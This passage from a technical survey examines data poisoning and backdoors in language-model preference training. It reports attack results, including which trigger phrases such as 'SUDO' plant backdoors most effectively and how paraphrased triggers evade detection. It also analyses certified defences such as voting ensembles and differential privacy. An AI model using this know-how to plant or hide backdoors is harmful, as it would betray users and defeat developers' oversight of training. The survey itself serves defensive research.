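DPO was therefore not much easier to attack than RLHF when the poisoned examples were chosen at random, since the threshold for RLHF was about 5%. Selecting the examples greatly reduced the number needed against DPO, but had given Rando and Tramèr no comparable advantage against RLHF. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that RLHF's two stages protect it against selected poison. The comparison is imperfect because most of the RLHF runs made only one pass over the training data. Selection also requires knowledge of the model under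 attack, because the most useful conversations to poison for Llama 2 hardly overlapped with those for the other two models.

The same study also flipped labels without adding a trigger, to make the model more harmful on every prompt, but this took far more poisoned data. On Mistral, even randomly chosen poison with a trigger had a larger effect than selected poison without one, and the untriggered attack needed selected poison in 25% of the data to match random poison in 50%. An average-case guarantee therefore limits the kind of damage that was already harder to cause in these experiments.

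One of the defences they tried resembles trimmed maximum likelihood, which discards the pairs that fit worst. With 5% of Mistral's training data poisoned, removing the 10% of examples with the highest loss left most of the poison. Removing the examples with the *lowest* loss removed about 60% of the selected poison but missed most of the random poison. These results agree with the earlier calculation, in which poisoned pairs become easy to fit once the model has learned the trigger. They are only indirect evidence about Mandal and colleagues' full procedure, which does more than a single round of trimming.

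### Twenty-one models and many triggers

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) extended the DPO experiments to 21 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. One attack poisoned 3% of an Anthropic preference dataset to make a model mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla or Trump, whenever a prompt ended with "What do you think?". Averaged over four subjects, the trigger raised the frequency of mentions by 82 percentage points in Qwen-1.5-14b but by less than one point in Yi-1.5-9b. Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less so in others.

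Without the trigger, the frequency of mentions stayed within two points of an unpoisoned model's for 18 of the 21 models. The clearest exception was Llama-2-13b, where it changed by 7 points on average and by 16 for Starbucks. A backdoor can therefore affect behaviour even without the trigger, and average performance may then reveal it.

A second attack poisoned 5% of another dataset to make answers worse in one respect when the trigger was present. With the trigger, helpfulness, as scored by a separate reward model, fell by 21 to 58 points, while honesty fell by less than 12 points in every model. Without the trigger, the average change across the four qualities tested was below 1.5 points for all 21 models.

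The wording of the trigger made a large difference. In Llama-3-8b, "SUDO" raised the frequency of Tesla mentions by 97 points, "energy saving mode" by 94, "What do you think?" by 6 and "please" by 7. Fu and colleagues observe that triggers which fit badly into the surrounding text tend to work best. The theory of coverage may explain this, because honest comparisons are more likely to contain "please" than "SUDO" and so to limit what the model learns about "please" as a trigger. But "think", also a common word, still raised the frequency of Tesla mentions by 57 points, so how often a trigger appears in honest data can't fully explain the differences.

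Some of the backdoors also responded to inputs that the attacker had never used in training. When Llama-3-8b was trained with the trigger "What do you think?", that phrase lowered its helpfulness by 48 points, and "What are your thoughts?" lowered it by 19. In another experiment, the clean prompts included a line giving the year as 2022 or 2023, while the poisoned prompts gave it as 2024 or 2025. The same model then scored about 63 for helpfulness when the line gave the year as 2020 or 2021, and between 28 and 32 when it gave 2026 or 2027. Inputs that activate a backdoor count towards the trigger probability p even if the attacker never used them. This means p can change after release, since hardly any prompt gives the current year as 2027 before that year arrives.

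Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoned share from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the frequency of mentions rises roughly linearly with the share. Their fitted curves suggest that very small shares do not change a model substantially, although they conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can. If the logarithm is natural, the curve for Tesla in Qwen-1.5-14b implies that 0.1% poison raises the frequency by about 17% of its starting value, while each full percentage point multiplies it by nearly five.

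### Triggers without a fixed wording

A trigger string that recurs in hundreds of prompts is easy to find by counting repeated phrases. *AdvBDGen* (Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2026) replaces the string with paraphrases, so that each poisoned prompt has its own trigger. A language model writes the paraphrases. Training rewards it for preserving each prompt's meaning while producing text that a larger model can distinguish from the original and a smaller model cannot. When the smaller model was left out of training, the rewriter inserted the same string every time.

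With 3% of the data poisoned, models trained with DPO learned these triggers about as well as they learned a fixed sentence. Paraphrases made with the help of Mistral 7B also worked against Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B. When the researchers sampled 100 rewrites of each test prompt, an average of 40% to 60% activated the backdoor, compared with 10% to 20% for ordinary rewrites in an informal style.

For these backdoors, p is the probability that an ordinary user happens to write a prompt the model treats as one of the paraphrases. Counting how often a particular string appears cannot measure p. A standard test of how predictable the wording is does not distinguish the poisoned prompts from ordinary text, but the model can still treat them differently.

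### A fixed number of poisoned examples

All these studies of preference data report poison as a share of the dataset. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* examines whether the share is the right measure. In the main experiments, the researchers pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones proportionally more text, and inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger.

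The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. It worked with 250 even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

Fine-tuning on example answers gave the same pattern in an attack meant to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed, which is consistent with Manoj and Blum's theory. The model behaved normally without the trigger, including on prompts that contained a similar string.

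Under these conditions, a guarantee stated in terms of ε looks stronger as the models get larger. If a tampering term of 5ε applied to the pretraining runs, with ε as the poisoned share of the training text, the 250 documents would add at most 0.000175 to the gap of the smallest model and 0.000008 to that of the largest, although the backdoor worked equally well in both.

Rando and Tramèr had concluded the opposite about RLHF, that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned examples. The policy trained on about 2,550 triggered prompts in two passes at 3% poison and roughly 2,100 in one pass at 5%, yet the backdoor was weaker after the two passes. But repeating a prompt may have less effect than adding a new one, and they never varied the amount of clean data. If the backdoor depends on the number instead, about 2,100 altered comparisons might also be enough in a dataset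 of a million, where they would make up only 0.2%. The near-constant result does not settle this, because it covers neither preference learning nor whether a backdoor from pretraining survives later safety training.

### No trigger attack on the provably robust algorithms

These experiments show that a trained language model can perform well on average and still have a backdoor. None of them attacks a method with a proven bound in terms of ε against an adversary who can rewrite chosen examples, so they don't show that the algorithms of Zhang, Mandal or Zhou and their colleagues would learn a backdoor.

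*PoisonBench* provides the closest test because it includes rDPO, a variant of DPO designed for noisy labels. In Llama-2-7b, rDPO gave almost no protection against the trigger, which lowered helpfulness and harmlessness by an average of 28.6 points after training with rDPO and 30.0 after ordinary DPO. Fu and colleagues describe rDPO as more vulnerable than DPO, but that holds only for helpfulness, and by half a point. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes that work on noisy preferences typically assumes random errors, not an attacker who chooses which comparisons to corrupt.

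*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) does assume such an attacker. One of its methods removes the K pairs with the greatest potential effect on training and runs DPO on the rest. The theorem holds for every set of at most K flipped labels, but it bounds the error in the training gradient, not the model's behaviour on a particular prompt. Like Zhou and colleagues' adversary, this attacker cannot add a trigger to a prompt. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) calculate how few flips can steer a linear reward model, a setting close to Zhou and colleagues' theorem. In their experiments on language models, however, the attack aims to make answers longer and uses no trigger.

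Existing trigger attacks also fall outside the one theorem that would protect every input. For a linear reward with 4,096 features, the width of Llama 2 7B, the limit given earlier is about eight altered conversations in Rando and Tramèr's dataset. Their smallest attack altered 212, and they trained the whole network, not just a linear layer.

A more informative experiment would train the trimmed estimator on a few dozen fixed features, so that the condition could hold for 212 altered conversations. One of the features would represent the trigger combined with a harmful answer. The researchers could then vary the number of honest comparisons that contain the trigger, from none to many times the number of poisoned ones. If there are none, the theorem gives no protection, and the researchers could learn only from the experiment whether the estimator picks up the backdoor.

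## Certificates for one input: voting ensembles and differential privacy

A laboratory that cannot meet the full-coverage condition can still get a guarantee for a single prompt. It can have models trained on separate data vote on the answer, or add enough random noise during training to hide the effect of any single record. Neither method requires knowing the trigger or how often it occurs, but both guarantees hold only for small amounts of poisoned data.

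### Seventeen votes to three

Suppose a laboratory splits its training data into 20 separate parts, called shards, and trains one model on each. For every input it returns the answer that most of the models give. An altered example can influence only the model whose shard contains it. At worst, the attacker gains complete control of that model and switches its vote from the leading answer to the runner-up. The leader loses a vote and the runner-up gains one, so the lead shrinks by two. After k altered examples it has shrunk by at most 2k, and the answer cannot change if

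votes for the leader − votes for the runner-up ≥ 2k + 1

A vote of 17 to 3 has a lead of 14. Six switched votes would leave a result of 11 to 9, and a seventh would produce a tie, so the largest possible k, which is the certified radius for this input, is 6.

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) use this rule with deep neural networks. They assign each example to a shard with a hash, a fixed calculation on the example's content, so adding or deleting one example never moves another to a different shard. They also sort the examples in each shard and fix the random seeds, because the proof requires that the same shard always produce the same model.

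An edited example may hash to a different shard. The edit then affects two models, because one loses the original and another gains the false version, so a radius of 6 covers only three edits. When the attacker changes only labels, Levine and Feizi avoid this by ignoring the label when they assign shards. A laboratory could also put all of an annotator's work into one shard, if nobody can forge an annotator's identity. The radius would then be measured in dishonest annotators, however many comparisons each falsified.

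### Agreement with clean training

The rule uses only the votes on the given input, so it applies to a triggered prompt even if ordinary users never type the trigger. It also works when the laboratory has only the poisoned data. If that data is at most k changes away from the clean dataset, a lead of 2k + 1 implies that training on the clean data would have produced the same answer.

Suppose an attacker has planted a backdoor in 9 of the 20 models. All 20 agree on an ordinary prompt, so the radius is 9, but on a triggered prompt the clean answer wins by only 11 votes to 9, so the radius is 0. The laboratory can treat the low radius as a warning and either decline to answer or pass the prompt to a person.

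Published results usually give the share of test inputs that reach a given radius. Levine and Feizi certify at least half of MNIST's test images against more than 500 insertions or deletions, and at least half of those in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, against nine. These shares are averages over clean images, so they do not show how the models would vote on a triggered one. The laboratory therefore has to compute the radius for each input it receives.

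Even a large certified radius does not protect against an attacker who has altered more examples than the radius covers. Rando and Tramèr's smallest attack altered 212 conversations, which would be about ten per shard if the data were split into 20 shards. If ten were enough to plant the backdoor in every model, a triggered prompt would get 20 votes for the harmful answer and a radius of 9. The certificate would be correct, because nine further changes could not alter the result, but it would not cover the clean dataset, which is 212 changes away.

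When the amount of poison is within the certified radius, the certificate guarantees only that the model gives the same answer it would have given after clean training. If a chatbot trained on clean data would comply with a harmful request, the certificate guarantees that the chatbot trained on poisoned data also complies.

### How much poison a vote can tolerate

The lead can never exceed the number of shards, S, so the radius is at most about S/2. If each shard holds n examples, the dataset has N = Sn examples, and the largest share of them that the vote can tolerate is about

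(S/2) / (Sn) = 1/(2n)

For a given corruption fraction, the size of the dataset doesn't affect how many examples each model can train on. To tolerate a corruption fraction of 1%, each model must learn its task from about 50 examples, and for 0.1% from about 500. To withstand all 212 altered conversations in Rando and Tramèr's dataset, a laboratory would have to divide that dataset into at least 425 shards of 100 conversations, and all the models would have to agree. This assumes that no edit moves a conversation to another shard.

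Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose that no method can tolerate much more poisoning than voting does. Suppose the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to classify a particular input reliably. They conjecture that an adversary can then reduce any learner's accuracy on that input to chance by inserting and removing a number of examples proportional to N/n, where N is the size of the training set. With that many changes, a random sample of n examples is likely to include a poisoned one. A vote among models that each learn from n examples tolerates about N/(2n) changes, so if the conjecture is true, voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

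Wang and colleagues prove one result for a case that resembles a rare trigger. There are M equally common inputs with unrelated labels, so the learner can only memorize, and it needs about M examples to see a given input. A dataset of N examples contains about N/M copies of that input, and the adversary can relabel them. For an input with probability p, the tolerable number of changes is therefore of order pN, so the threshold is again where the trigger is about as common as the corruption. A learner can do better on triggered prompts if it generalises from ordinary prompts and ignores the trigger string. The number of examples it needs, n, then doesn't depend on p, and voting can protect against a trigger that no honest example contains.

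The conjecture is about attacks on a known input. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture may overestimate the power of attacks on overall accuracy, because the false examples needed to ruin one prediction may differ from those needed to ruin another. A backdoor attacker has less need to divide the false examples among different predictions, since one trigger can work on many requests.

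Older results on attacks against a chosen input also depend on how the adversary's budget grows. In their example with two circles, Gao and colleagues let the adversary change a fixed share of the data, but they also prove that learning and certification are possible if the budget grows more slowly than the dataset. Suppose, for example, that a voting ensemble must tolerate changes to √N of its N training examples. With a million examples, the laboratory needs 2,001 shards of about 500 examples to tolerate 1,000 changes. With 100 million, it needs 20,001 shards of about 5,000 to tolerate 10,000 changes, so each model gets ten times as much data and the vote still covers the whole budget. If the adversary can instead change a fixed share ε of the data, a shard in such an ensemble can never hold more than about 1/(2ε) examples. Hanneke and colleagues prove that an error proportional to ε is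 unavoidable in this case, however much computing power the learner has.

A more data-efficient learner increases the tolerance because it can learn from smaller shards. Wang and colleagues changed only the data augmentation, the altered copies of images that each model sees in training. This doubled the vote's certified robustness on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on a set of German traffic signs, without reducing accuracy.

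### When one altered example does not capture a model

The 2k + 1 rule makes the worst-case assumption that a single false example can switch any model's vote. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*, instead calculate, for each shard and each possible answer, how many labels must be flipped to make that shard's model give that answer. They then find the smallest total number of flips that overturns the majority.

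Suppose ten models vote 8 to 2 and ties go to the leader. The attacker must switch four votes to change the result, so the usual rule certifies three changes. But if switching each vote takes 50 flipped labels, the result withstands 199 flips.

This changes the best number of shards, because a model trained on more data can be harder to switch. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, the median radius was 219 flipped labels with 10 shards and 173 with 1,000. A single model with no voting kept some certified accuracy up to 1,000 flipped labels, or 2% of the training set. These certificates are exact only for infinitely wide neural networks, whose training reduces to a simpler computation, and are approximate for very wide real networks. They also assume that the adversary changes only labels, so they don't cover triggers added to training images.

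### Language models, one token at a time

A classifier gives one answer, but a language model writes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, adapt voting to sequences. The models vote on the first token, add the winner to the prompt, then vote on the next token, and so on.

Each vote has its own radius, but the radius for the fifth token assumes that the first four are unchanged. If poison alters the second token, the models vote on the fifth after different text, and the original radius no longer applies. Ghitu and Wicker therefore use the smallest radius among all the tokens so far. If the number of changes is within this minimum, the first token cannot change. The second vote then follows the same text as before, so the second token cannot change either, and the same reasoning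 applies to each later token in the certified passage.

Ghitu and Wicker call this property stability. It is often stricter than necessary, because a refusal that begins with "Unfortunately" instead of "Sorry" is still a refusal. Their second property, validity, only rules out particular harmful outputs. Suppose 20 models vote on the first token of a reply, with 9 votes for "Sorry", 8 for "I", 3 for "Unfortunately" and none for "Sure". One changed example could switch a vote from "Sorry" to "I" and make "I" the winner, so the stability radius is 0. To make "Sure" win, the attacker must take votes from both leading tokens. Six switched votes can at best produce a tie at 6 votes each, and seven are enough to win outright. Their algorithm, Targeted Partition Aggregation, computes a lower bound on the number of switched votes needed to make any chosen token win. The bound applies only to outputs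 that the defender has listed, so it does not rule out the same harmful advice in other words.

For their tests on preference data, Ghitu and Wicker split an Anthropic dataset into 20 shards and used DPO to train three small models on each shard. The table shows the share of test prompts whose first token was certified against k changes, and the average number of tokens certified from the start of the answer. The run-off variant adds another round of voting between the leading candidates.

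| Model and voting rule | First token, k = 1 | First token, k = 5 | First token, k = 9 | Tokens, k = 1 | Tokens, k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B, plain vote | 94.6% | 70.2% | 45.5% | 6.1 | 0.5 |
| Gemma2-2B, plain vote | 86.3% | 45.2% | 9.6% | 5.8 | 0.3 |
| Qwen1.5-4B, plain vote | 91.8% | 67.4% | 22.5% | 6.3 | 0.5 |
| OLMo-1B, run-off | 100% | 96.3% | 62.0% | 8.1 | 0.8 |
| Gemma2-2B, run-off | 100% | 90.6% | 42.4% | 8.3 | 0.8 |
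| Qwen1.5-4B, run-off | 100% | 94.8% | 53.9% | 8.0 | 1.3 |

With 20 shards, the plain rule can give a radius of at most nine, and only when all the models agree. In a dataset the size of Rando and Tramèr's, nine changes are about 0.02% of the conversations. Even at k = 1, the certificate covers only the first six to eight tokens of an average answer.

The validity results extend further. The output to rule out was the more helpful but potentially unsafe answer recorded in the dataset. The attacker could not make the models continue with that answer until an average of 20 to 25 tokens had passed at k = 1, and about 8 or 9 at k = 9.

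Certifying 100 prompts together raised the average at k = 9 to at least 21 tokens. This collective certificate is larger because the same nine changes have to defeat many prompts at once. It guarantees how many prompts stay safe, but not which ones. An attacker who cares about a single triggered prompt can use all nine changes on it, so the individual certificates are the relevant ones for backdoors.

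Ghitu and Wicker also tested the ensembles against an actual trigger attack. They poisoned about 10% of the preference data with the *PoisonBench* attack that makes a model mention a chosen subject. The attack worked less well on the ensemble than on a single model in all 24 comparisons. In the three cases where it raised the frequency of mentions by 40 to 49 percentage points in a single model, it raised the frequency by less than 6 points in the ensemble.

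The certificates do not explain this success, because they cover at most nine changes, and poison spread at random through 10% of the data reaches every shard. However, each model in the ensemble trained on only about a twentieth of the poisoned examples, and for 250 steps instead of 5,000. If the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, as the experiments on pretraining suggest, smaller shards could have weakened the backdoor even without the vote. The published comparison does not include a single model trained on one shard, which would show how much the vote itself contributed.

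Larger certificates need many more models. In another experiment, Ghitu and Wicker trained a model to choose among 150 software tools, with 50,000 examples split into 500 shards of 100. The median radius was 249 insertions or deletions, which is close to the maximum and equal to 0.5% of the examples. If edited examples can move between shards, each edit counts as a deletion and an insertion, so the same radius covers 124 edits, or about 0.25%. The ensemble chose the right tool in 67% of cases, compared with 40% for the model before this training.

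One reply from all 500 models took 150 seconds on a single graphics processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Running the models in parallel would remove the delay but require far more hardware. Training only the last three layers of each model made replies about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median radius to 163. Letting the models vote on whole phrases also saves time because they compare results less often. On long phrases, though, the votes may be split among slightly different wordings, which shrinks the lead.

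Ghitu and Wicker conclude that supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, is more secure than DPO. But their two experiments also differ in task and number of shards, so the evidence is weak.

All the models in these ensembles start from the same pretrained model, and the certificates cover only the data used after pretraining. If the pretrained model has a backdoor, every member of the ensemble may inherit it and vote for the attacker's output.

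### Limiting the effect of each record

Differential privacy limits how much a training record can affect a model, rather than how many models it can affect. Researchers developed it to protect people whose records are in a dataset. A randomized training algorithm has privacy parameter η if changing any one record multiplies the probability of any set of possible trained models by at most e^η.

An attacker who alters r records can be treated as making r changes in turn. Each multiplies the probability by at most e^η, so together they multiply it by at most e^(rη). Now fix an input x and consider all the models that would give a bad output on it. They are one set of possible trained models, so

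P(bad output on x after training on altered data) ≤ e^(rη) × P(bad output on x after training on clean data)

The clean distribution does not appear in this derivation, and x can be a triggered prompt that no ordinary user would ever send.

With η = 0.1, ten altered records multiply the probability by at most e¹, or about 2.7, and a hundred multiply it by at most e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If clean training would produce a model that answers x badly with probability 0.1%, ten altered records raise that probability to at most 0.27%. Beyond about 70 records, the bound exceeds 1 and no longer restricts the probability. If the clean probability is one in a million, the bound after a hundred records is still only 2.2%. The protection is therefore strongest against outputs that clean training would almost never produce.

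These probabilities are taken over the random noise in training. The bound holds for any input chosen without knowledge of that noise, including a planted trigger, which the attacker has to choose before training. The bound does not cover a prompt found by searching the finished model for bad answers, because that prompt depends on how the noise turned out.

Practical methods limit how much each record can contribute to an update and then add noise to it. For neural networks, these methods usually satisfy weaker definitions than the one above. A common weaker definition adds a small constant to the right-hand side of the bound, so it cannot guarantee that a bad output has a probability below that constant.

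### Certified actions and certified returns

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use private training to certify both single actions and the expected return, the average total reward of a run. They train 50 copies of a policy, each with fresh noise, and in every state take the action that most copies choose.

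The calculation for an action is simplest under the pure definition of privacy. Suppose 90% of all possible copies would choose the leading action in some state and 5% would choose the runner-up. After r altered records the leader's share is at least e^(−rη) × 0.9, and the runner-up's is at most e^(rη) × 0.05. The leader stays ahead as long as

r < ln(0.9 / 0.05) / (2η)

With η = 0.1, this certifies 14 altered records.

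The laboratory has to estimate these shares from the copies it has trained. Even if all 50 copies agree, it can be 99.9% confident only that the leader's true share is above about 87%. If one rival action had the other 13%, the radius at η = 0.1 would be 9. A larger radius requires more copies or more noise.

Liu and colleagues compare their results with *COPA*, which certifies actions by voting. The comparison uses two Atari games, with 976 recorded trajectories for Freeway and 3,648 for Breakout. The table gives results for a standard learning algorithm, at the noise level where the private policies earn about as much reward as COPA's. The shares in the last column are calculated from the published radii.

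| Game and method | Average return | Mean radius in trajectories | Share of trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, private training | 16.6 | 58.7 | 6.0% |
| Freeway, *COPA* | 16.4 | 10.1 | 1.0% |
| Breakout, private training | 320.8 | 7.6 | 0.21% |
| Breakout, *COPA* | 325.7 | 6.6 | 0.18% |

Private training did much better in Freeway but only slightly better in Breakout. Without noise, the average return was 20.1 in Freeway and 385.4 in Breakout, so the noise needed for the certificates reduced the return by about a sixth in each game. More noise enlarges the radius but reduces the return further. In Breakout, a noise level of 2.0 raised the mean radius to 16.9 trajectories but reduced the return to 268.4.

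The radii are averages over the states the policy visited. A state with a trigger needs its own certificate, as with votes on images.

If the adversary edits single steps instead of whole trajectories, the mean radius in Freeway is 145.5 steps, or about 0.007% of the two million recorded. A trajectory in this log has about 2,000 steps, so a certificate for 58.7 trajectories covers far more altered data. The appropriate certificate depends on whether the attacker interferes during data collection or edits the data afterwards.

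The bound on expected return follows from the same privacy property. If the total reward is never negative, the expected return after r altered records is at least e^(−rη) times the expected return after clean training. At η = 0.1, six altered records can remove at most 45% of the expected return. With their own privacy accounting, Liu and colleagues certify that Freeway policies lose less than half of their return when up to 7.17% of trajectories are poisoned. For Breakout policies, the same guarantee holds up to 2.05%.

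They give the corresponding figures for *COPA* as 0.008% and 0.0075%. But 0.008% of 976 trajectories is less than one, so that figure cannot refer to the same dataset. *COPA* also bounds the reward of a specific run. It searches every run that poisoned actions could lead to, and the number of runs grows exponentially with their length. The comparison in Freeway therefore stopped at 400 steps, although a game normally lasts 2,000. The search also requires a game without randomness and a limited set of actions. Private training can certify expected return without either condition, and Liu and colleagues also test it on a simulated running robot with continuous movements.

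Like other bounds on an average, this one permits a backdoor with a rare trigger, but its proof supports a stronger conclusion than the paper states. The proof works for any non-negative score that someone could have fixed before training, including the expected return when a particular trigger is present in every run. With η = 0.1 and five altered records, the policy keeps at least 61% of the return that clean training would have earned with the trigger present. This holds for each possible trigger, so the defender does not need to know which one the attacker chose. This stronger guarantee corresponds to the triggered average in the earlier comparison. However, it covers only expected return over the noise in training, and it becomes weak after a few dozen altered records unless η is very small.

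### Triggers of limited size

Voting ensembles and differential privacy guarantee that a triggered input is treated as it would be after clean training, but not that adding the trigger leaves the answer unchanged. Ghitu and Wicker still list triggered backdoors as an open problem, although their certificates apply to a prompt that contains a trigger.

Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, developed a certificate specifically for backdoors in which the attacker changes images by a limited amount. They make many copies of the training set, add different random noise to the images in each copy, train a model on each and take a vote. If r training images contain the same trigger pattern, the pattern cannot have affected the result as long as its length is below

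σ / (2√r) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A and p_B are bounds on the shares of votes for the two leading classes, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The length of a pattern is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. Weber and colleagues train models on the poisoned data and compute the vote shares from those models' predictions on the triggered image they receive.

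For example, with σ = 1, p_A = 0.9, p_B = 0.1 and a single poisoned image, the pattern can have a length of up to 1.28. With 100 poisoned images, the limit is 0.128. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing just one pixel from black to white gives a length of 1. The certificate also only guarantees agreement with a model trained on the same labels without the pattern, so the attacker's mislabelled images can still affect the result.

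*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) removes several of these restrictions. Rose and Oprea train each model on a small random sample of the data, and can add noise to the images, the labels and the input received after training. They use f-divergences, which measure how much two probability distributions differ, to bound how far an attacker can shift the distribution of these noisy samples. From this bound they calculate whether the majority vote could change. The attacker's budget has separate limits for the number of altered examples, the size of each change, false labels and the change to the final input. The certificate can therefore guarantee that a triggered image gets the same answer from the poisoned system as the original image would get after clean training.

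Sampling accounts for most of the improvement over *RAB*. If 1% of the training images are poisoned and each model trains on 100 random images, a model receives one poisoned image on average, and about 37% of the models receive none. In *RAB*, every model trains on all the poisoned images. On the task of telling handwritten ones from sevens, with trigger changes of length at most 1, *RAB* certified almost no test images once more than 0.5% of the training images were poisoned. Rose and Oprea, using 10,000 models, still certified over 45% of test images with 2% of the training images poisoned.

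The benefit of limiting the size of each change shrinks quickly as the limit grows. In a test on MNIST where the attacker altered only training images, a limit of 1 gave much larger certificates than sampling alone, but with a limit of 2 the difference almost vanished. This matters for language models because a small change in pixel values has no obvious counterpart when the change is an appended word. Without a limit on size, the certificate from sampling covers only the altered training data. Like the vote among shards, it then guarantees that the triggered prompt gets the same answer as it would after clean training, but the trigger could still change that answer.

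## Guarantees for subgroups, worst fractions and shifted distributions

Certificates protect a single prompt against a limited number of altered examples. Conditional guarantees cover more inputs at once by bounding the average loss within part of the input distribution, such as the worst 1% of prompts or each group on a list. Researchers in statistics and fairness want them because a good overall average can hide bad results for a minority. Triggered prompts are also a minority, though usually far smaller than the groups these researchers consider.

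### The worst fraction of inputs

*Statistical Learning with Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) defines conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level α as the average of the worst α-fraction of the losses. At α = 1%, it is the average loss on the 1% of prompts that the policy handles worst. *Just Train Twice* (2021), which tries to improve accuracy for unlabelled groups, uses the fact that CVaR bounds the average loss on every subpopulation of size α.

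*Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class* (2023) equivalently defines CVaR as the largest average loss obtainable by reweighting the inputs without increasing any input's weight by more than a factor of 1/α. Triggered inputs with total probability p < α can therefore receive a total weight of at most p/α. Making a policy fail on those inputs raises its CVaR by at most p/α, which is 10⁻⁷ for p = 10⁻⁹ and α = 1%.

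If the CVaR is at most U, the average loss on triggered inputs is at most Uα/p. With U = 0.05, this limit is 500,000, which has no effect because the loss can't exceed 1. The limit falls to U only when α is as small as p.

A learner has to estimate the average loss on the worst fraction from its training data. With a million comparisons and α = 1%, it averages the 10,000 highest losses. With α = 10⁻⁹, the worst fraction is a thousandth of one example, so the estimate is the highest loss in the dataset. If no honest example contains the trigger, the learner can learn nothing from that estimate about the right answer to a triggered prompt.

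Training to reduce CVaR can help the attacker. Suppose poisoned examples make up 0.1% of the data and all have losses among the highest 1%. Training on the CVaR of that 1% gives them 10% of the weight, a hundred times their share of the data. Trimming, by contrast, discards the examples with the highest losses.

### Shifted distributions

Distributionally robust optimisation trains a model to do well on every distribution within a certain distance of the training distribution D. These distributions form a ball whose radius is that distance. One common measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a distribution Q is the average of log(Q(x)/D(x)) over inputs x drawn from Q. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

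Let Q contain only triggered prompts, in their usual proportions. Each is 1/p times as likely under Q as under D, so the divergence is log(1/p), or about 20.7 nats for p = 10⁻⁹. A smaller ball can still contain distributions in which the trigger is much more common than usual. Raising the share of triggered prompts from p to s costs

s · log(s/p) + (1 − s) · log((1 − s)/(1 − p))

nats. With p = 10⁻⁹, a radius of 0.1 allows a share of 0.7%, and a radius of 1 allows 5.9%. If the average loss is at most U on every distribution in the ball, the average loss on triggered prompts is at most U/s. With U = 0.05, that limit is 7.4 at a radius of 0.1 and 0.85 at a radius of 1. A limit of 0.1 requires s = 50% and a radius of 9.7 nats.

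The KL ball does better than CVaR here because the radius it needs grows only with the logarithm of the increase in weight. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) describes robustness over a divergence ball as a worst-case mixture of CVaRs at different levels, but calls it challenging to link the radius precisely to the size of a subpopulation.

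These limits assume that someone has proved the bound U for a ball around D itself, including rare inputs. A learner has only a sample of n examples, and a KL ball around the sample contains only reweightings of those examples. Putting all the weight on one example gives a KL divergence of log n from the sample, which is 13.8 nats for a million examples, so increasing the radius beyond log n adds no new distributions. If the only triggered examples are poisoned, the reweighting can only emphasise their false labels.

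### Distributionally robust preference optimisation

The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes robust preference training as a hedge against shifted preference data. In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) develop two variants of DPO, one for KL balls and one for Wasserstein balls. Both are meant to protect models against differences between annotators and users, for example across regions or cultures.

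The practical KL variant sets a temperature τ instead of a radius, and weights each example in proportion to e^(loss/τ). The experiments on Llama models use τ between 0.005 and 0.1. The corresponding radius depends on how much the losses vary. If the losses were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, τ = 0.1 would correspond to a radius of 0.5 nats. The same calculation gives 200 nats for τ = 0.005, far above log n, the maximum for n examples, so almost all the weight would fall on a few examples. A low temperature can therefore produce a very large radius, but the learner still gets no information about a trigger that is absent from honest data. At τ = 0.1, an example whose loss is 0.5 higher than another's gets about 148 times the weight, which is dangerous if that example is poisoned.

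The theorems of Xu and colleagues assume that the training data are an uncorrupted sample, that the policy is log-linear, and that every distribution in the ball covers every feature direction. A KL ball with a radius of 20.7 nats contains the distribution restricted to any set of prompts with probability 10⁻⁹, and some of these sets will cover certain directions very badly.

Other methods allow only part of the data to shift. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) allows for changes in the preference labels but not in the prompts, which it assumes come from a well-understood and controllable process. An attacker who types a trigger changes the prompts, so this kind of robustness does not address the attack.

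*TPO* (2026) uses separate balls for the weights of predefined groups, for prompts within each group and for preferences. It measures changes in group weights by total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute changes. A radius of 0.1 lets a tenth of the weight move to any group, however rare. If "prompts with this trigger" were one of the groups, its weight could rise from one in a billion to 10%. But someone would have to define that group and supply enough honest data to estimate the loss on it.

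### Measuring how far inputs move

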